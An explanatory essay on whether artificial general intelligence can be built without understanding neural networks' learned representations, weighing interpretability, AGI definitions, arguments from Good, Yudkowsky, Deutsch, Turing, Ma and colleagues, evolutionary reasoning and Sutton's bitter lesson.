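# Whether artificial general intelligence can be reached without understanding what neural networks learn

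## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Most current attempts to build one rely on neural networks, programs in which many simple numerical units pass values to one another along adjustable connections. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of these connections, called weights. During training, the network also develops internal representations, which are its own ways of encoding its inputs. Some researchers hold that people must understand how these representations form and what they contain before AGI can be reached. Others hold that enough training, with enough data and computing power, can produce AGI without that understanding.

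The question is live because developers have already built very capable systems that they cannot fully explain. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company publishes its research on model internals, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that leading AI developers admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. Estimates of how much people understand vary widely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put it at less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton was answering Cammarata, who argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now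 understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The two views may be less opposed than they look, since identifying what a neuron responds to is much less than explaining what the whole network does with it.

### How training produces representations nobody specified

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network small enough to follow by hand. It has three inputs, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. The correct output is y when x is 1, and z when x is 0. Two "hidden" units, h1 and h2, sit between the inputs and the output. Each multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. It then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called "relu". The output unit multiplies h1 and h2 by its own weights, adds the results and a bias, and uses a function called a sigmoid to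 convert the total to a number between 0 and 1, which is the network's estimate of the probability that the answer is 1.

Gradient descent is the procedure that finds the weights. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

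new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all those rates of change in one backward pass through the network, using the chain rule of calculus.

Suppose the starting weights are these (in practice they are random), with every bias at 0:

- h1 = relu(0.5x + 0.2y − 0.1z)
- h2 = relu(−0.3x + 0.4y + 0.6z)
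- output = sigmoid(0.5h1 − 0.4h2)

The network next receives the example x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, for which the right answer is 1. Then h1 is 0.7, h2 is 0.1, and the output is sigmoid(0.31), or 0.577. With the error measure the textbook uses for yes-or-no targets, the error signal at the output is 0.577 − 1 = −0.423. Each hidden unit's signal is this number times the weight that connects the unit to the output, which gives −0.212 for h1 and +0.169 for h2. The rate of change for a weight going into a hidden unit is that unit's signal times the input the weight carries. With η at 0.1, the weight from x to h1 rises from 0.5 to 0.521, and the weight from y to h1 rises from 0.2 to 0.221. The weights from x and y to h2 fall from −0.3 to −0.317 and from 0.4 to 0.383. The weights from z do not change, because z is 0. After the output weights and the biases are also updated, the same example gives 0.605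 instead of 0.577.

That step uses no information about what h1 should represent. h1 became more responsive to x and y only because its connection to the output happened to start positive, and h2 became less responsive because its connection happened to start negative. The textbook's run used a smaller learning rate and made 10,000 passes through the eight possible inputs. The table compares the resulting weights with a set that a person designed for the same task.

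| | Designed by hand | Found by training, in one run |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | relu(x + y − 1) | relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74) |
| h2 | relu(−x + z) | relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84) |
| Output | sigmoid(10h1 + 10h2 − 5) | sigmoid(−4.42h1 + 6.64h2 + 4.95) |
| Error | about 0.7% | 1% at worst |

In the designed version, one unit detects "x and y", the other detects "z but not x", and the output is on if either unit is. In the trained version, h2 roughly detects "x and y". But the output is on by default, and h1, which is active in every case except "z but not x", holds it down. This works about as well, though few people would have designed it that way. Other training runs end with quite different weights. According to the chapter, it is difficult even here to explain why the result works, and easy-to-explain weights like the designed ones do not arise in practice.

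The activity of h1 and h2 is a very small latent representation, which is the pattern of internal activity that a trained network uses to encode its input. Training produces this pattern without designers specifying it. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explained that the task fixes the inputs and outputs but not what the hidden units represent, so the learning procedure in effect determines that. One of their networks learned facts, such as who is whose aunt, about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input carried no information about nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mostly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also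 got the remaining four facts right.

The way that network's representations are organised can be called its latent structure: which concepts they encode, how the concepts relate, and how the network computes some concepts from others. Most of its hidden units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position on the tree had nearly the same representation, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

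Large language models differ from this mainly in size and in how hard they are to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model as taking in words, turning them into long lists of numbers called activations, and then producing words again. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, calls the region between input and output the model's latent space, and notes that its individual dimensions do not correspond straightforwardly to features people would recognise.

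### What there is to understand

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes, in terms people can follow and test. The field has no agreed definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a function is interpretable to a user if the user reaches the same results as the function when given its inputs translated into human terms. On that definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees, since the results may match for some inputs and not others. Checking every input is impractical even for an image of 100 black-or-white pixels, which has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, so any practical check has to use a smaller set of concepts that summarise the input. The thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) adds that an account must connect with things people already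 understand, because its audience is human.

Mechanistic interpretability is the more ambitious branch, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal parts and their interactions. Elhage and colleagues (2021, quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) compared this to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, before its priorities moved over the past year towards safety work with nearer-term results.

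"Understanding latent structure" can still mean three different things, and the little if-then-else network is enough to pull them apart.

The contents of a trained network are what its parts encode and how they combine. For example, h1 is inactive only for "z but not x", and its activity pushes the output toward "no". Researchers can disagree about what even a single unit encodes. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and researchers long took this as evidence that networks encode unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

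How training forms the contents is a separate question from what the contents are. Answering it means explaining why training led from a particular starting point to particular weights, and why other runs reach different ones. *Information Structure in Mappings* likewise lists how representations are structured and how they change during training as two questions. The update rule is one line long and its users know it completely, but knowing the rule is far from enough to know what it will produce.

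General principles, by contrast, are facts about the task, and they hold whether or not anyone has trained a network. For example, no single weighted sum of x, y and z can separate the inputs whose answer is 1 from those whose answer is 0, so any network of this kind needs a hidden layer. The counterpart for intelligence as a whole would be a theory of what any system needs in order to learn, abstract and reason.

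Understanding one of these does not provide an understanding of the others. The textbook presents the principle and the update rule but reports that the trained weights were still hard to explain. Someone could also, in principle, catalogue every unit in a large model and still have no theory of intelligence. An argument that AGI requires a science of intelligence therefore does not by itself show that anyone must decode trained networks.

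### What "prerequisite" commits a person to

A prerequisite is something without which nobody can reach the goal. Something that only makes the goal quicker, cheaper or safer to reach is not a prerequisite, though it may be well worth having.

Write A for "someone builds an AGI" and U for "its builders first understood its latent structure". The strongest version of the claim is that A is impossible without U, or in terms of probability:

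P(A | not U) = 0

A single AGI built without understanding what neural networks learn would refute the claim that this understanding is necessary. No amount of evidence that interpretability helps would prove the claim, because such evidence shows only that AGI is more likely with the understanding than without it. The probability without it could still be 0.5 or 0.9. An AGI built with full understanding would not prove the claim either, since other routes might also work. Past failures to build AGI without the understanding are weak evidence for the claim, because they may have had other causes, such as too little computing power.

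The claim comes in three strengths.

| Reading | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In-principle | No route to AGI exists without understanding latent structure | One AGI whose builders lacked that understanding |
| Practical | The routes developers now follow will stall short of AGI without that understanding | One of those routes reaching AGI; before that, steady progress on the abilities where the stall was due |
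| Safety | Developers can reach AGI without that understanding, but not safely | A reliable way to show that a general system is safe without understanding its internals |

The in-principle and safety readings contradict each other. If no one can build AGI without understanding it, an unsafe AGI that nobody understood cannot exist, so a good argument for the safety reading does not support the in-principle reading. The safety reading is also the hardest to test by waiting. If an AGI that its builders did not understand had done no harm after a year, it might be safe, or its builders might have been lucky.

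All three readings leave open how much understanding is enough. Every developer knows the network's architecture, training objective and update rule. If knowing these counts as understanding, the in-principle reading is trivially true of anything that developers train. If understanding requires a complete account of every weight, that reading is very hard to believe, given how far people have got without one. Interpretability comes in degrees, as Barbiero and colleagues argue, so anyone who makes the claim should say how much understanding they mean.

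### Structure in the machine and knowledge in its builders

Even if a general system must contain a certain structure, its builders don't necessarily have to understand that structure. A common candidate is a world model, an internal model of how an environment responds to actions or changes over time. Perhaps no system can be generally intelligent without one, but it would not follow that anybody has to know what the world model looks like, or even that it is there.

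The toy network is a counterexample to the inference. Its task requires an intermediate representation, so logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, fails on it. Gradient descent produced the representation, and the people who trained the network could barely explain it. They had to know the general principle that such a task needs a hidden layer, but that knowledge did not extend to what the layer learned.

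To conclude that people must understand the necessary structure, the argument needs the further premise that training will not find that structure unless someone who understands it steers the training there. This premise is empirical, and the practical reading depends mostly on it.

Published statements do not always distinguish between the two. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls for explainability to become "a foundational component of general intelligence". It means that AGI systems should be able to give the rationale for their decisions through mechanisms built into their architecture, although the phrase sounds like a demand on the builders. A system could meet that requirement even if its developers could not trace how it did so. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes latent representations as effective because they capture the underlying structure of an environment, but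 also as lacking a built-in vocabulary that would tell people what they mean. On that account, the structure can be present and useful before anyone can read it.

### How the definition of AGI changes the question

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that a definition of AGI should "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". One reason it gives is that this focus helps identify characteristics that are not necessarily prerequisites for AGI, even if they are interesting to study. The paper grades systems by performance and breadth. A system counts as "Competent AGI", the level the paper takes to match most earlier uses of the term, if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Under this definition, people can decide whether a system qualifies without looking inside it, and understanding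 what it has learned can matter only as a step towards building it. A footnote allows that mechanistic interpretability may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions may use such measures. People would then need interpretability to recognise an AGI, but that would not mean they needed it to build one.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and give each a tenth of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. The tests target narrow abilities so that a system cannot use a strength in one to hide a weakness in another. A model that could not store new long-term memories would score at most 90%,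 however well it did on the other abilities. This makes the practical reading easier to support, because a single ability that present methods cannot supply would be enough to stall progress toward AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not state whether performance in response to prompts is sufficient. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

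François Chollet, whose definition ARC Prize uses for its benchmarks, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. ARC Prize's short version is that an AGI matches the learning efficiency of humans. The reasoning is that developers with unlimited training data can train a system to be skilled at almost anything, which hides how well it generalises on its own. A model could therefore equal educated adults on every test Hendrycks and colleagues set, after reading far more than any adult could, and still not count as AGI. This makes high scores somewhat weaker evidence against the practical reading, because a score that came from more data may reflect no gain in efficiency. But the definition doesn't require the builders to understand the system.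 If scaling (the use of more computation, data and parameters) happened to produce a network that learned new tasks as efficiently as a person does, it would pass Chollet's test whether or not anyone could explain it.

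## The view that intelligence must be understood before it is built

The view that an AGI's builders must first understand it is almost as old as the field of AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He wrote that to design one, people "need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both".

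Good asked only for "more" understanding. He held that the machine's builders need a rough theory of thought, but he doubted that they would need a detailed knowledge of semantics. He thought the machine would have to store meanings and not just sentences, because storing meanings takes fewer links. If 100 different sentences can express each idea, a memory that stores meanings needs one link to associate two ideas, while a memory that stores sentences needs 100 × 100, or 10,000. Good therefore offered a theory of how a brain might physically hold meanings, in overlapping groups of neurons that become active together. He thought an artificial neural network could learn semantics from reward and punishment, much as a child does, if people chose the network's parameters well and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. They would find good parameters by a mixture of speculation, theory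 and experiment.

### The argument from the rarity of minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a stricter view. His *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes a world where people can add but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up sums that experts have typed in, and return an error for 200 + 200. Some commentators want to type in more sums, while others want to wait for faster computers, scan a brain, or train a neural network to add without finding out how it does so. Nobody tries to work out what addition is. Yudkowsky compares these commentators to people shooting blindfolded at "a small target in a vast answer space".

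Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, made the same complaint about real AI research. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need the concept of lift. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who found their work difficult but didn't realise they needed chemistry.

The reasoning behind these comparisons runs roughly as follows:

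1. Working minds are extremely rare among possible programs.
2. A search that no theory of intelligence guides will not find one.
3. There is no other way to get a mind without a theory, such as copying an existing one.
4. Therefore, somebody must understand intelligence before anybody can build it.

Minds are surely rare among possible programs. A one-megabyte program is a string of 8 million bits, and nearly all of the roughly 10^2,400,000 such strings do nothing useful. But good chess programs and good image classifiers are also very rare, so rarity alone doesn't show that a search will fail. A tiny fraction of an enormous space can also contain many solutions. Different training runs of the small network in the previous section, for example, ended with different weights that worked.

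Yudkowsky himself rejected the premise about copying. He granted that a neuron-by-neuron duplicate of the brain would eventually work, and that rerunning natural selection would too, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. This concession refutes the claim that AGI is impossible in principle without understanding. It leaves the weaker claim that ignorance makes the work slow, costly and unpredictable. Even that claim can be overstated. The Montgolfier brothers built balloons that flew, even though they thought the lift came from smoke rather than hot air.

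### Why gradient descent is a problem for the argument

The premise about search is the weakest. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10^100 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, finding the combination could take that many tries, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 1,000 tries are enough. Yudkowsky's blindfolded shooter is in the first situation. Gradient descent is closer to the second, because one backward pass through the network shows which direction to move every weight to reduce the error. The number of possible programs then matters much less than whether a series of small improvements leads from random weights to a mind.

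This objection was raised well before large language models existed. When members of the forum LessWrong reread Yudkowsky's post some years later, one replied in *Seq Rerun* that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand, but work". Experiments also count against the parable about addition. Researchers have trained small networks to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, and only afterwards worked out that the networks were using Fourier transforms.

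One argument for this view is that gradient descent can only improve a network at a task somebody has specified, and nobody can specify the task that matters for AGI. The best-known version comes from the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. Yet the field had "made no progress whatever" in six decades, according to a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Deutsch thought the field lacked a theory of how people create new explanations. A programmer can usually specify what a program should do by describing the right outputs, but nobody can describe a new explanation in advance without already having it.

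Deutsch's view of learning comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the editor's introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch holds that scientific theories are "bold conjectures", which people test against evidence but do not derive from it. If that is right, deriving a network's weights from data looks like the wrong kind of procedure.

Training often produces abilities and representations that nobody specified, which is a problem for this answer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained their family-tree network only to name relatives, but it also learned to encode nationality and generation. Natural selection produced people who explain things, though nobody specified explanation as a goal. So even if nobody can specify creativity, training for something else might still produce it. A defender of Deutsch can reply that a trained network only recombines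 what was in its data, but settling that claim requires looking at what trained networks produce.

A different answer is that gradient descent has worked only because people had already narrowed the search by choosing the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections whose weights training adjusts) and the objective. In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022) point out that random searches over architectures have not found one that is effective for general tasks. They also think a poor objective can make a successful search useless. For example, a network trained in the usual way to label images may end with "neural collapse", where its final representation of an image holds only the label. This satisfies the objective but discards most of the information about the image.

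### Deriving a network from principles

Ma and colleagues go further than the others by showing how understanding could come first. They state what learning is for and derive the network from that statement. They call the result a "white-box" network, in which every operation has a known purpose.

Their principle of parsimony is that an intelligent system should find the simple structure in what it observes and store it compactly. For example, all the images of a rotating pen lie on a single curve, even though each image may have millions of pixels. The network should turn each class of objects into its own flat region of the representation, as independent as possible of the regions for other classes. To measure how well it does this, Ma and colleagues use a quantity called rate reduction:

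ΔR = R(all features) − average of R(features of each class)

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZ*)

A feature is the list of numbers that represents one input. Z is the table of all the features, Z* is that table with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and α is a constant that depends on the precision required. R is roughly the number of bits needed to record a feature to that precision, and it grows with the volume the features fill. A high ΔR therefore means the features are spread out overall but tightly packed within each class.

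Take two classes with one feature each, both of length 1, at an angle of 37 degrees, and set α to 1. R is then 0.87 bits for the two together and 0.5 for each class alone, so ΔR is 0.37. It would be 0.29 if the features pointed the same way and 0.5 if they were at right angles. The network has to move them apart, and calculus gives the direction:

new feature = old feature + η × (expansion − compression), rescaled to length 1

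The expansion term pushes all the features apart, and the compression term pulls each class together. With η at 0.5, one step widens the angle to 44 degrees and raises ΔR to 0.40.

That step is one layer of the network. Its weights are calculated directly from the features that enter it, so developers don't have to start with random weights and train them by backpropagation, although they can use backpropagation to fine-tune the weights later. Stacking more steps gives a deep network called ReduNet. Several of its parts match ones that engineers had already found useful.

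| Step in the derivation | Part of a familiar network |
|---|---|
| Add the change to the old feature | Skip connection, as in the image network ResNet |
| Estimate which class a feature belongs to, so as to compress it with that class | Nonlinearity (a softmax) |
| Rescale each feature to length 1 | Normalisation |
| Treat shifted copies of an image as the same thing | Convolution |
| Approximate the expansion term, so that it depends on how similar the features are to one another | Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer |

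The match with the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, is looser than the others. It needs an approximation and some extra learned matrices, and Ma and colleagues only conjecture that transformer layers perform this kind of compression.

Parsimony alone could throw away too much, as neural collapse does. The paper therefore adds a principle of self-consistency, which requires the system to be able to regenerate what it observed. One network encodes an image as a feature, a second turns that feature back into an image, and the first encodes the new image again. The system then compares the two features rather than the pixels of the two images. The first network is trained to detect differences and the second to remove them, so each improves against the other.

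This derivation is impressive, but it is weak evidence that understanding has to come first. Engineers built ResNets and transformers without a theory of rate reduction, and kept them because they worked. Ma and colleagues speculate that successful architectures have been getting steadily better at imitating this kind of optimisation. If so, engineers found the right structure by trial and error before anyone could explain what made it right. That would suggest that intelligent systems need a certain structure, but that people can build them without knowing what it is.

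Even a white-box network would leave much of its latent structure unexplained. Its builders would know that a layer separates dogs from cats, but not which visual details it uses. Most of these authors were asking for a theory of what any mind has to do, rather than an account of what a trained network has learned. Deutsch wants a theory of creativity. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) tries to break general intelligence down into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

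### Whether people could work out the algorithm

Even if building intelligence requires a theory of it, people may not be able to find one. The economist Robin Hanson raised this concern in reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 post, arguing that some systems are just "a mass of details" and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. He later calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough for the sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

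*A Dialogue on AGI* (Azerbayev, 2022) reduces this disagreement to the "legibility hypothesis", which holds that the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome is legible enough for a person to deduce and reverse-engineer. One speaker, Gottfried, gives this a probability of about 95%. He argues that if one programmer could write the Python interpreter, a complex program of about a megabyte, then surely the whole field of AI can manage the small part of a two-gigabyte genome that deals with intelligence. The other speaker, Edmund, puts the probability at about 1%, because evolution did not select the algorithm to be easy to understand and it may depend on ideas that are completely alien to people. Edmund seems right that the Python example is a poor guide. Its author was writing a program to do a job he already understood, which is much easier than working out how somebody else's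 program does a job that nobody can define.

Each speaker says that his view of how to reach AGI depends on his figure. Gottfried expects a conceptual breakthrough, and Edmund expects large networks and gradient-based learning. But the figures alone can't support either view, because they cover only one of the two routes. The probability that training can reach AGI without the insight also matters. The table gives the chance that at least one route can lead to AGI, assuming the two are independent.

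| | Training alone cannot work | Training alone has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility 95% (Gottfried) | 95% | 97.5% |
| Legibility 1% (Edmund) | 1% | 50.5% |

Gottfried's 95% estimate makes research on the theory of intelligence look worthwhile, but training might still produce AGI first. To conclude that a breakthrough is necessary, he also has to show that training alone cannot work. He argues that it cannot because a child can learn what a giraffe is from one photograph, while deep learning models need millions of examples. Edmund replies that the comparison is unfair because the child starts with the results of millions of years of evolution and the network starts with nothing. Anyone who accepts Edmund's 1% estimate and also believes that understanding is a prerequisite should conclude that people will almost certainly never build AGI, but few people who call understanding a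 prerequisite seem to believe that.

The hypothesis also concerns only the algorithm that evolution happened to produce. A different algorithm might be easier to understand, just as an aeroplane is easier to understand than a bird. The genome contains instructions for building a brain that learns, not the things an adult has learned. Understanding it would give people a theory of learning, but not an account of what any particular mind or trained network represents.

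### How these views have changed

Deutsch seems to have changed his view the least. In a later talk, which Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, he maintained that there was no sign of AGI being imminent and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. This makes his position difficult to test, because no improvement in task performance, however large, counts against it. A trained system that produced good new explanations would count against it, but people would then have to agree on what made the explanations new.

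In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, which LessWrong published as *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, Yudkowsky recalled having said that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had gone further than he thought the approach could go, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He said he was trying not to be wrong about GPT-5 "in the same way that I've been wrong before". In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer. He expected it to come from companies that were scaling up systems nobody understood.

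His readers still argue about how large a reversal this was. Some say that in 2008 he was attacking only bad reasons for optimism, such as the idea that a program will be intelligent because it resembles a brain in one respect. He never said neural networks could not work. But he listed running the best available neural network algorithms on a very powerful computer among the ways people fool themselves, and *Artificial Addition* contains the line "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." That is hard to read as anything but a prediction that building without understanding would fail.

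Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that even if people could build an AI without knowing how it worked, they would have no grounds for expecting a good outcome.

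## The view that general intelligence can be produced without understanding it

The British mathematician Alan Turing took the opposite view fifteen years before Good's essay. He expected that people would teach machines to think without knowing exactly how the machines did it. Later writers have reached a similar conclusion from evolution, the record of AI research and the history of engineering.

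### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a computer to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about 1,000 digits a day, sixty people would take fifty years to write that much, even if they discarded nothing. He therefore proposed to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so there would be little to program.

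Most of the content would then come from teaching. Turing thought rewards and punishments could do only part of this, because each conveys at most one bit, so teaching a billion bits that way would take at least a billion of them. He wanted the teacher to use language as well.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

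Turing's view of learning also conflicts with Yudkowsky's later picture of minds as a tiny target. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions, so even a random search might do well. He had little evidence for this. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views in general. He had taught a few things to one simple child machine, but he did not consider the experiment a success.

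A sceptic can find a good reply in Turing's own account, where the teacher is ignorant of what the machine has learned but somebody still has to design the child. Turing expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine whose basic design people had already tested. To find that design, experimenters would build a machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who "can trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of a change that will fix it. So Turing thought people could succeed without knowing what a machine had learned, but would succeed sooner if they knew why it failed. If good designs are hard to find, a search that would take fifty years with that knowledge might never succeed without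 it.

### What evolution did without understanding

Nobody has to guess whether a process without understanding can produce general intelligence, because natural selection already has.

One of Darwin's Victorian critics complained that, on Darwin's theory, anyone can have a "perfect and beautiful machine" because "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He meant this as a refutation, but in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes the passage and accepts it as a vivid statement of what Darwin had found. Dennett names the critic as MacKenzie and dates the passage to 1868, but the critic was apparently Robert Mackenzie Beverley, whose book *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* was published in London in 1867.

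Dennett pairs Darwin's idea with one of Turing's, that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Before electronic computers, the people who did scientific calculations were called computers, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that the work did not require their knowledge. Dennett calls such ability "competence without comprehension" and thinks comprehension grew gradually out of it.

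Only Darwin's idea bears on whether builders have to understand what they build. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without understanding it, but its designers understood arithmetic well. Dennett compares the food sieve of the caddis fly larva to a lobster trap, which works in much the same way. The people who made lobster traps understood most of the reasons for their design. Nobody, including the larva, ever understood the reasons for the sieve's design, and human intelligence came about in the same way as the sieve.

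Some writers infer that intelligence must be fairly easy to produce, since evolution produced it blindly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that this inference is hasty because, even if intelligence rarely evolves, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did.

Two possible universes each have 1,000 planets with life. Intelligence evolves on 900 of them in the easy universe and on one in the hard universe. A visitor who thinks they are equally likely to be in either universe lands at random on a planet with life and finds intelligent life there. The odds are now 0.9 to 0.001, or 900 to 1, in favour of the easy universe. People, unlike the visitor, did not reach their planet by random selection. In both universes, every civilisation that studies its own history finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. That finding has a probability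 of 1 in either universe, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom use a much harder case, in which intelligence evolves on one in 10^1000 planets with life, and the fact that people exist does not by itself rule out even that.

Not everyone accepts this reasoning. It relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers like them. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your existence favours theories with more observers. The easy universe has 900 civilisations and the hard one has one, so this addition returns the odds to 900 to 1 in favour of the easy universe. In the 10^1000 case, the same rule would outweigh almost any contrary evidence, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

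Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that the selection effect cannot distort. They use octopuses, because people could exist without clever octopuses but not without clever ancestors. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extremely hard. Great luck could still have been needed to evolve nervous systems, which happened only once, or to get from crow-level to human intelligence.

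The timing of evolution is further evidence that it probably did not need a long series of very improbable steps to produce intelligence. If intelligence requires n such steps, one after another, the chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to t^n. With more steps, the planets that succeed therefore tend to do so closer to the end of their habitable lives. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and may have had about 1.1 billion left. The share of successful planets that finish at least this early is roughly (4.5/5.6)^n, which is about 21% for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred.

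The selection effect does little to weaken the claim that general intelligence can in principle be produced without understanding it. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, it arose here without anyone understanding it. The selection effect is a problem for people who hope to produce intelligence the same way again.

Doing it again by brute force would also be absurdly expensive. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10^25. A simple computer model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need

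10^25 neurons × 10^9 years per year × 10^3 operations per second = 10^37 operations per second

Their full range runs from 10^31 to 10^44, depending mostly on how detailed the neurons have to be. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 reached 10^16. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, so a better-directed search could need far less computation. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they doubt that it would be enough.

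They put more weight on the looser argument that if evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, clever engineers will probably find it too. This is a reasonable argument for expecting AGI, but it gives little reason to expect AGI without understanding, since understanding may be what makes the engineers clever. Dennett mentions tobacco plants that glow in the dark because they carry firefly genes. Such plants are biologically possible, but he puts the chance that they would evolve without human help at nil.

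### The bitter lesson

Gradient descent is a much more efficient search than natural selection. The case for trusting it comes mostly from the history of AI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training systems with rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that use human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

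Chess researchers had tried to build human knowledge of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but later replaced these methods with neural networks that learn their own features.

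Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much computation after twenty years. A method that can use all the extra computation will probably overtake one that relies mainly on what its designers knew at the start. Researchers keep adding human knowledge because it helps in the short run, but it tends to make their methods more complicated and less able to use more computation.

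He also wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. He argued that they should instead build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

This history is slightly simplified. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, judged positions by thousands of features, many of which people had chosen and tuned with a grandmaster's help. Modern vision networks use convolution, as Sutton acknowledges, and convolution relies on the human insight that a cat in the corner of an image looks like a cat in the middle.

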